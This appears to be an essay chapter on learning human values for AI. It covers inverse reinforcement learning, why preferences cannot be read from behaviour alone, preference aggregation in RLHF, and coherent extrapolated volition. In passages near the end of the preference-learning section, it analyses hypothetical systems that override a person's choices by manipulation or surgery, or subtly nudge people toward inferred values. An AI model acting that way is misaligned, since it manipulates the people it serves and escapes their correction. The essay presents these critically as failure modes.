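A system that consults simulated people can at best predict accurately what they would say. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* stresses that an accurate prediction doesn't show that what they say is right. Suppose the person in Christiano's room thinks for a thousand years and concludes that wild animals suffer so much that it would be better if none existed. Engineers might check every step of the simulation, find no mistake, and still not know whether they should want the result.

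Some people would say that the right answer simply is whatever the person would conclude under ideal conditions. But the process of reaching that conclusion could go wrong. Isolation might distort the person's thinking, or a simulated community might bully its members into agreement. Anyone who calls the resulting answer a failure is judging it by some standard other than the process itself. Defenders can reply that the people inside know about these dangers and will take precautions, but this helps only as long as they keep seeing them as dangers.

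A wrong judgement also does more harm in some designs than in others. A system that copies a mistaken doctor makes roughly her mistakes with roughly her abilities, whereas a maximiser that takes her considered opinion as its objective applies superhuman ability to the same mistakes.

Engineers can test the model's predictions, at least over short periods, by asking the smoker tonight and comparing her answer with the model's. No similar test would show whether the opinion she would hold after a thousand years is wise. The same difficulty arises within an hour, because even if a model predicts perfectly that she will light a cigarette at nine and regret it at ten, the designers still have to decide whether the smoking or the regret was the mistake.

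## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

To tell whether the smoking or the regret was the mistake, a system has to work out, from the woman's actions alone, both what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions. Researchers call the assumed rule for turning wants into actions a planner. It has to account for habit, temptation, poor foresight, false beliefs and anything else that can keep people from doing what they want.

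### From behaviour back to a reward function

The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three ways of solving it.

Take a woman who walks to work through a park every morning, which takes her ten minutes, although the road would take seven.

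1. The designers describe her surroundings as a set of states (each junction and path), the actions open to her in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. They also set a discount rate γ, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step she has to wait for it. They leave the reward function blank.
2. They record her policy, meaning what she does in each state.
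3. They choose a planner. Ng and Russell assumed that she acts optimally.
4. They search for reward functions that would lead this planner to her recorded policy.

With an optimal planner, the last step comes down to a set of inequalities. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward she can expect from state s onwards, and suppose that rewards depend only on where she is. Then her policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

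Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next states s′. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines. Her reward for standing at the present junction is the same whatever she does next, so it drops out, and only the places her actions lead to make a difference.

A reward function that gives zero to everything satisfies all of these inequalities, because both sides are zero. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. The walk through the park also fits a mild liking for trees, a passion for trees, and a fear of traffic, as long as the park is worth three extra minutes to her. Designers often narrow the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as minutes, trees and cars.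 They then look for weights whose best policy would produce the same expected amount of each feature as her walks, but the all-zero reward still meets this condition.

Some of the differences between these reward functions don't matter. Doubling every reward changes nothing she would do. Nor does potential shaping, which attaches an arbitrary number Φ to each state and alters the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

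R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is high in the park, she receives a bonus on entering and a penalty on leaving, and the two cancel after discounting. Other differences matter as soon as circumstances change. If building work lengthens the park route to twenty minutes, a system that assumes she loves trees will still send her that way, while one that assumes she mildly likes them won't.

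### Cake 88% of the time

An optimal planner cannot explain why somebody with a clear preference has cake on most days and salad on others. The usual replacement makes random errors, and makes costly errors less often than cheap ones:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

U(a) is the utility of action a, or its long-run value if it has later consequences. The number β controls how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best option. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. With only two options it gives

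P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(cake) − U(salad)]))

Suppose she picks cake 88% of the time. The formula gives 88% whenever β times the utility gap equals 2, so the data determine that product but not β or the utility gap individually.

| β | U(cake) − U(salad) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | She prefers cake and chooses fairly carefully |
| 1 | 2 | She prefers cake more strongly and chooses more carelessly |
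| −2 | −1 | She prefers salad and usually picks what she wants less |

If one β fits all her decisions, the choice between the first two rows is harmless, since halving β doubles every utility gap and leaves her best plan the same. The choice matters if she is more careful about jobs than about lunch. If her β is 2 for jobs but 1 for lunch, a system that assumes 2 for both will give food half the weight it should have relative to her career.

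A negative β would be a strange description of someone's whole life, but it is roughly how a dieter describes lunch. The 88% fits a dieter who wants the salad and usually gives in just as well as it fits a woman who loves cake. Researchers exclude the third row by assuming that β is positive, which no record of lunches could establish.

Even the remaining 12% can be read in two ways. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that economists independently arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities. In the economists' version, the person makes no errors. Her choices look random from outside because she knows things that the researcher doesn't, such as that the cake was stale on Tuesday. If the economists' reading is right, a system that treats the salads as errors and brings her cake every day would be wrong on about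 one day in eight.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong showed how general the difficulty is. A person's behaviour rules out no reward function, even if the system has her entire policy π and can therefore predict everything she will do. They consider pairs (p, R) of a planner p and a reward function R. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward function, outputs exactly what she does. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and outputs π regardless.

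They also show how much harm this could do. Whatever policy the system adopts, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. This is a worst case, not an estimate of the likely harm, but observation alone can't rule it out.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theorem shows that this doesn't work here, because three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

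| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and smokes by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Each thing she does is exactly what she wants, and she never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option |

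The proof works by converting programs into one another. Suppose the shortest program for her behaviour is a million bits long. Any compatible pair can be turned into a program for her behaviour by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. A program for her behaviour can also be turned into any of the three absurd pairs by adding a few lines, so none of them is much longer than a million bits. A sensible account can be turned into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner minimise instead of maximise. The two reversals cancel, so her predicted behaviour stays the same. The program barely grows, but the new reward function represents her as wanting the opposite of everything she really wants.

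Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible pair is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to specify what counts as rational where people disagree about it, as Americans and Indians did when psychologists asked them to explain the same behaviour. The standard way of preferring simple explanations halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so if the sensible pair needs even a hundred bits more than an absurd one, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰. Mindermann and Armstrong give reasons for thinking the sensible pair is more complex, but they haven't proved it. The sign reversal doesn't depend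 on this conjecture, though, and a method that can't distinguish a person's wishes from their opposites is useless for choosing an objective.

The length of a program depends on the language, but only someone who already knew the sensible pair could design a language that expresses it in a single character. Counting running time as well as length does not change the result either.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No observation will change their relative probability, and nobody needs to choose between them to make predictions. But a system that acts on someone's preferences has to choose, because it will either bring the cigarettes or hide them.

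### A complete record of what someone would do

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about data. In his "easy goal inference problem", the designers have unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They only have to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was still unsolved and that researchers had made very little progress on the general case.

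The table leaves nothing to predict, so a better predictor can't help. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but Christiano observes that here a perfectly accurate model only leads to an exact imitation of the person. To do better than she does, the system must discard some of her behaviour as error. It uses the error model to decide which parts to discard, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair". He doubts that anyone could learn it by the usual methods, because the table doesn't mark which actions are mistakes.

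He also doubts that psychology will supply it. If pressed for a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, his best single guess would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone building such a system wants. Advances in cognitive science might show that the question was badly posed.

Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. Rawat and Rust report that Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. They also describe economists who inferred what Danish car buyers want from their purchases under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The economists calculated that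 a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off. But they measured "better off" by preferences they had inferred by assuming that buyers choose rationally. If buyers regularly misjudge what fuel will cost them, the calculation treats that mistake as a preference.

Christiano expected this to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. People are much less rational at those tasks, and a superintelligence would presumably be asked to do them.

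### A planner that is slightly wrong

Whether a roughly correct planner gives a roughly correct objective depends on how the planner is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors still allow a correct inference. If designers assume that people act optimally, they can be sure of identifying the best policies only if that assumption is exactly true. If they use the exponential model instead, they can still identify the best policies as long as the real person is most likely to take the best action in every situation. A careless shopper meets this condition, but the smoker who wants to stop doesn't, because in the evening she usually smokes.

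A system that can't carry out the best policy must choose among the others, so the ranking of all policies matters too. The exponential model guarantees that the full ranking is correct only if the designers' one error is in the size of a positive β.

Inferred preferences are more sensitive to errors in the discount rate than to errors in β. Skalse and Abate presumed in the earlier paper that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct preferences, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they found that it may not. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The same holds for errors about how actions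 affect the world.

In the example of the woman in the park, a small error about how she discounts the future can lead to a large error about what she wants. Suppose she discounts by 0.95 per step and the designers assume 0.96. The system could then infer that she gets a reward of 9,600 for entering the park and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At the assumed rate, the penalty is worth 0.96 × 10,000 = 9,600 when she enters, so the two cancel and her behaviour gives no evidence against them. At her true rate, the penalty is worth only 9,500, so each visit has a net gain of 100. If the system then planned for her using the correct rate, it would send her through the park at every opportunity. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by a thousand would raise the gain to 100,000, and they would still cancel at the assumed rate.

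Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors far larger than 0.01 are likely.

Small errors in the record of behaviour can also matter. People who pick cake 50.1% of the time behave almost identically to people who pick it 49.9% of the time, yet under the exponential model they have opposite preferences. Confusing the two does little harm if both are close to indifferent, but a lot of harm if they care a great deal and choose very carelessly. We again need to know β to tell which case applies.

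These theorems limit what anyone can guarantee, but typical errors may be much smaller. An algorithm that prefers small or sparse rewards would be unlikely to infer a bonus of 9,600. Skalse and Abate point out that the problem with the discount rate disappears if only one transition in the environment carries any reward. Such restrictions help only if the person's true preferences satisfy them, and the preferences of people who care about many things at once do not.

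### Adding assumptions, asking, and changing the situation

Mindermann and Armstrong think the task may still be possible. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will determine the rest.

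Armstrong has since tried to work out what the assumptions should be. He starts from comparisons that people make in their heads, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)", which vary one thing and hold the rest constant. His procedure would collect many of these, sort them, and combine them into one utility function, using people's preferences about their own preferences to adjust the weights. It would also correct for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly expects it to make him happy and respected, the procedure would record that he wants happiness and respect, and discard his desire for the date.

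This gives the system something other than behaviour to work from, as the theorem requires. But the designers now have to find such comparisons in a brain and extend them to situations that nobody has imagined. One reader of the plan said he had no idea how to extend his valuing of conscious happiness to an arbitrary physical system, since he couldn't tell which systems contain a mind. Another remarked that once the designers have fixed the procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left for the system to check its answer against. Armstrong also expects that people would tend to reject a machine's account of what they truly want, and suggests that if the result were safe enough, the AI might subtly nudge them towards it. It is hard to see how anyone could then tell whether people accepted the result because it was correct or because the AI had nudged them.

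An appendix to the theorem uses a poker game to illustrate what looking inside a person could achieve. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confident manner suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Reading her decision procedure would settle which motive she has if it showed that she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good. This would be harder with a brain than with a computer program whose variables have helpful names, because somebody would first have to establish which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

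The simplest way to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes is to ask her. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that learn both from demonstrations and from pairwise comparisons, in which someone says which of two courses of events is better. The algorithms infer what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The designers supply the list of relevant values beforehand, and the method assumes that values guide the agents' behaviour and that a weighted sum describes how agents trade them off. Both test cases, firefighting and choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, are simulations.

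Asking people what they want helps a great deal in practice, but it doesn't escape the theorem, because an answer is one more thing a person does. The smoker's policy includes saying "I want to give up" at noon as well as lighting up at nine, and all the absurd pairs fit both actions. Her answer settles the question only if the designers assume that what people say about their wants is better evidence than what they do. That assumption is often sensible, but it is normative, and people's accounts of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

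Watching people in more varied situations solves part of the original problem. If the park route lengthens by a minute each week until the woman switches to the road, the system learns how much she values the park. Jiang and Singh helped to formalise a version in which a system acts for a person through a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, they show it what they wanted, and the aim is to keep such surprises few. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that varying the environment can resolve this kind of ambiguity when the person acts optimally. But it can't resolve the ambiguity they describe, because they assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

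Designers can still learn a lot from experiments on real people if they add an assumption about what those people care about. If a canteen moves the cake from the till to a back shelf, and a woman who used to choose it 88% of the time now chooses it 40% of the time, most observers would conclude that its position had been tempting her. They are assuming that she doesn't care where the cake is. Without that assumption, the same figures also fit a woman who likes cake by the till and dislikes it on back shelves.

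### Learners, imperfect teachers and false beliefs

Several results from 2026 replace the assumption that the person acts well from the beginning with a weaker one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a new subscriber to a film service who tries every genre before settling on thrillers. A system observes what she picks but not how much she enjoys it.

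In one version, they assume only that her average loss, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. The system can then learn which option is best, and predicting that she will repeat her last choice is good enough for this. They proved that it can't reliably learn anything more detailed about her preferences. If she ends up watching only thrillers, for example, the system can't tell whether she likes comedies almost as much or far less.

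In the other version she chooses by the exponential rule, and her estimates of her own enjoyment converge on the truth. The system can now learn from her remaining errors how much more she enjoys one genre than another. If she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, then her reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by ln(60/30), or about 0.69, and her reward for comedies is higher than for documentaries by ln(30/10), or about 1.10. By counting choices in this way, the system can recover her whole reward function, given β and a fixed total for the rewards. It is conjectured, but not proven, that the system can also match her choice probabilities with a guaranteed accuracy. Both versions assume that she eventually learns what she enjoys, so they suit film tastes better than smoking, where practice can entrench the mistake.

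Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that anyone acts optimally. Their method learns from several imperfect people, and for each one the designers declare an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible result. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every person stays within their limit, so adding people can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues proved that with enough variety among the demonstrators, the remaining reward functions can come close to identifying the best behaviour even if nobody came near it. Experiments in small grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models were consistent with the theory.

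A reward function that gives every action the same value is never ruled out, so the designers need a further rule to avoid picking it. Setting the limits is a larger difficulty. The designers don't have to identify which of the smoker's actions are mistakes, but they do have to decide in advance how much worse all her mistakes together could make her life. If they assume that she falls at most 5% short of her best life, they exclude every reward function on which smoking is a disaster for her.

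Beliefs raise the same problem. Suppose a man rates the bother of carrying an umbrella at 1, and takes it whenever the chance of rain, as he sees it, times how much he minds a soaking exceeds 1. He takes it today. He may think rain has a 50% chance and mind a soaking at 3, or think it has a 10% chance and mind at 15, since either product is 1.5. If the true chance is 10%, in the first case he is mistaken and should leave the umbrella at home, because 0.1 × 3 is only 0.3, while in the second he is right to take it. His behaviour therefore fits a range of pairs of beliefs and preferences, and we can choose among them only with outside information, such as his own estimate of the chance of rain. Rawat and Rust's survey covers the inference of both, and the two research traditions it compares start by assuming that people maximise expected reward given what they believe. Under that assumption,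 mistakes come from false beliefs, which doesn't explain the smoker who believes the warnings and smokes anyway.

### Acting on the mistakes it finds

A system that has labelled some of a person's behaviour as error also has a reason to prevent that behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a system that can either assist a person or override her, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery, so that she pursues a new goal. The system assigns a 99% probability to her original wants still being what counts and 1% to the new goal counting instead. Suppose assisting her is worth 10 in either case. The system can pick a new goal that is extremely easy to satisfy, so that overriding her is worth 1,000 if the new goal counts, and that still leaves her original wants partly satisfied, which is worth 5 if they count. Overriding her then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99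 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the system overrides her.

If a person pursues her wants imperfectly, even a system with an exact model of those wants can raise its score by taking over her decisions, or by altering her until she makes them perfectly. She may well object to both. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet account for ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. Unless the inferred reward function happens to include a wish to make her own choices, the system will classify her resistance as another error.

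## Whose preferences the objective combines

Even if the system had the true utility function of everyone alive, it would still need a single number for each outcome, and a smoker, her doctor and a tobacco farmer would rank outcomes differently. The designers therefore need an aggregation rule, which combines many utility functions into one. Freeman's coefficients for respect and compassion and Hibbard's average of everybody's ratings are two such rules.

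### A weighted sum with the weights left open

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a few modest-looking assumptions leave only one family of rules. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the assumptions out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, so a utility function Uᵢ represents them.
2. The system's preferences meet the same conditions, so it has a utility function U.
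3. If everyone prefers one gamble to another, the system does too. (Proofs usually add that if everyone is indifferent, so is the system.)
4. Everyone agrees about the probabilities.

It follows that

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where the weights w are the same for every outcome x.

If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the system must be too, so its valuation can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages each person's expected utility, and it must average the system's too. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later writers have proved the result correctly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows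 that a system that only slightly violates the third assumption, unanimity, still has an objective close to a weighted sum.

But the theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose A and B have to live with one of three options.

| Option | A | B | Sum | B's scale × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 6.6 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

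The compromise has the highest total in the first sum and B's favourite has the highest in the second, yet both sets of numbers for B describe the same preferences. B is indifferent between the compromise and a gamble with a 60% chance of B's favourite and a 40% chance of A's. That gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on the first scale and 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the second, the same as the compromise in each case. B's choices cannot show which scale is right, because preferences among gambles leave the scale arbitrary, as *Measure of Morality* (2025) confirms.

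An arbitrary scale was harmless when the system served one person, but here the system chooses the compromise only if B's weight is between two thirds of A's and one and a half times A's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a theorem like Harsanyi's couldn't guarantee equal weights unless the sizes of the utilities were already meaningful.

Harsanyi thought they did. He proposed equal weights, arguing that an impartial person would choose as if they had the same chance of turning out to be anyone. But that person would have to judge whether being A with the compromise is better than being B with B's favourite, which is the comparison in dispute. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts how the political philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment and arrived at a different rule. As economists usually formalise it,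 Rawls's rule is that society should maximise the position of whoever is worst off. If one policy gives two people utilities of 1 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 each, the first is better under Harsanyi's rule because its total is higher, and the second is better under Rawls's because its minimum is higher.

Many comparisons between people are easy in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of weighing one person's dislike of wearing a mask against another's severe illness. They argue that such a judgement needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) uses a formula to derive unique weights from people's preferences alone, but somebody still has to decide that the formula is fair.

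### Using rankings alone

Designers might hope to avoid comparing scales by asking people only for rankings. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, who held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", proved that this route has a serious obstacle of its own. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings, and always gives a complete group ranking without cycles.
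- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If three people rank the options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Every option loses to another, so a maximiser given this objective would have no best option to choose.

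A sum of utilities on a common scale meets all four conditions when they are restated for utilities instead of rankings. The theorem doesn't rule it out because the sum uses the size of A's gain relative to B's loss, which rankings leave out. Measuring the intensity of each person's preferences on a separate scale doesn't provide this comparison, and Amartya Sen later extended the impossibility to that case.

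A popular remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, as the table above does. Suppose we add a fourth option, which A values at 0 and B would put at −1.5 on B's old scale. After rescaling, B's values for A's favourite, the compromise and B's favourite become 0.6, 0.84 and 1. The sums are now 1.6, 1.44 and 1, so A's favourite beats the compromise. Adding an option that nobody wants has reversed the group's ranking of these two, which breaks Arrow's third condition. If the objective covered every possible outcome, B's influence would depend on how bad the worst of them was for B.

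### What preference learning does with disagreement

The usual way of training chatbots on human preferences also relies on comparisons, in which people see two answers and pick the better one. Engineers then train a model to score answers, assuming that people's errors follow the exponential rule. They generally pool the choices of many people, and the scoring model gets no information about who made each one.

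Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, a score learned from different people's preferences ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Suppose three of five people rank the options X-Y-Z and the other two rank them Y-Z-X. 60% of people prefer X to each alternative, so X scores 60%. Only 40% prefer Y to X, but everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y scores 70%. Y wins, although most people prefer X to Y and X would win if Z weren't an option.

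The three supporters of X could also give X the highest average by lying. If they claim to rank Z second and Y last, Y's average falls to 40% and Z's rises to 50%, while X stays at 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who supply training data have an incentive to lie in this way whenever they care about what the model learns.

The main example Siththaranjan and colleagues give is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, so the answer with the information ranks higher when utilities are summed on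 a common scale. It ranks lower on the learned score, because 80% of users prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons whose context is hidden, even with an unlimited number of them.

The Borda count gives the same ranking as a sum when the differences between people act like the same random noise on every option. It tends to give less weight to extreme preferences than a sum does, which hurts the poor student but offers some protection against a small group of fanatics.

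Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a remedy on a data set in which judges had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. An ordinary scoring model trained on both halves gave the harmful answer a higher score on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They then trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Judging by the bottom of the range is itself an aggregation rule, closer to Rawls's than to Harsanyi's.

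### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's fourth assumption, that everyone agrees about the probabilities, is plainly false for humanity. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens without that assumption. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the cake's colour.

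No fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities produces this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and Bob's is the remainder, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, the robot gives her the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob gets the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions, and Critch and Russell show that even then it can't give both people an expected utility of 27.

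Their theorem concerns policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person, as that person sees it, without being worse for another. Such a policy must use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and must weight person j in proportion to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far)

where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that person j gave in advance to what the system has observed, given its actions. If Alice and Bob start equal and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. The robot gives Alice the cake. When people share the same beliefs, the P terms are equal, the ratio never moves, and Harsanyi's formula returns.

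If Alice and Bob disagreed like this about ten independent events and Alice's predictions all came true, her weight would be about 3.5 billion times his. A community whose religion had confidently predicted events that then failed to happen would also lose its say over everything else, including its schools and land. Bob would lose less if he had expected to learn from the first few cakes, because his later predictions would then have been better.

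Designers could still fix this rule in advance. At the outset the system maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where the weights are constant but each expectation E uses a different person's probabilities. It can't judge everyone's interests by one set of forecasts. Designers might prefer that it did, since a superintelligence would presumably predict better than either Alice or Bob, and a fixed sum would then be fine by the system's own forecasts. But Alice and Bob would each be turning down a deal that looks better to them. This matters to Critch and Russell because they want joint ownership of a powerful system to attract countries that would otherwise race to build their own.

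Preferences are also hard to combine when people discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that a system which consistently serves such people needs rewards that depend on past events as well as the present state.

### When the number of people can change

Any plan for the whole future also affects how many people will exist. If the objective adds up utilities, a trillion people whose lives are each worth 0.01 (10 billion in total) score higher than 10 billion people whose lives are each worth 0.9 (9 billion in total). Taking the average avoids this conclusion, but if everyone alive is miserable, the system can raise the average by creating people who are slightly less miserable.

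Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of conditions, even though most people find each condition hard to reject. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, applied such proofs to AI in 2018. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, summarises him as concluding that no single objective can satisfy all reasonable requirements. Eckersley took this as a reason to build uncertainty into the objectives of powerful systems.

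The argument shows that every complete ranking will conflict with some strong moral intuition, but not that every such conflict would be a disaster. Governments already make decisions that affect population size without a consistent theory to guide them. But they make these decisions piecemeal and can reverse many of them, whereas a maximiser with a fixed objective would follow the ranking whatever the result.

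### Coherent extrapolated volition

The rules described so far combine the preferences people have now, which may rest on ignorance or spite. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) instead proposes a system that works out what people would want if they were better informed and wiser, and acts where they would agree. It starts from everyone alive, whereas Christiano had one simulated person decide the answer.

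1. The system models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so the system concludes that he wants box B.
3. It allows for the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to grow out of it, the system doesn't count the murder among his wishes.
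4. It predicts how people would develop together, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. It estimates how far to trust the results. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now.
6. It looks for agreement between people. This isn't a majority vote, because a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about.
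7. It acts on the agreement it finds, and may start by replacing the whole procedure with one that people would like better.

If the predictions are too chaotic, the system is supposed to stop and leave the question open, or shut down. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted result and could only approve or reject it.

Yudkowsky argued for including everybody's preferences with a thought experiment in which members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. Telling them to adopt liberal values would be useless. The best advice they might accept is to distrust their present opinions and consult what all of humanity would want on reflection, and Yudkowsky thought he should take the same advice. He also hoped that a procedure that favours nobody would give people less reason to fight over who builds the machine.

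#### Whether people would agree

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants successful hunts and the chieftainship with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. More knowledge might not bring their wishes together. The result might also depend on the order in which people hear arguments and on which influences count as arguments. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* acknowledges that some things change people's minds without being good reasons, such as an image that in effect hacks the brain, so the procedure has to separate valid arguments from these other influences.

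Yudkowsky did not assume complete agreement. A later statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the system act only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things. If nearly everybody agreed that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but agreed on little else, the system would prevent some catastrophes and leave most other decisions alone. That failure would be much safer than enforcing the wrong answer, but it would fall well short of steering the future.

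Agreement is also hard to measure. Step 6 lets a strong wish outweigh a weak one, so the system has to compare how strong different people's wishes are. If B's wishes might be ten times as strong as the system estimates, it can't determine whether the 10% outweigh the 60%. Extrapolation may make B better informed, but it doesn't provide a common scale for comparing the strength of B's wishes with that of other people's.

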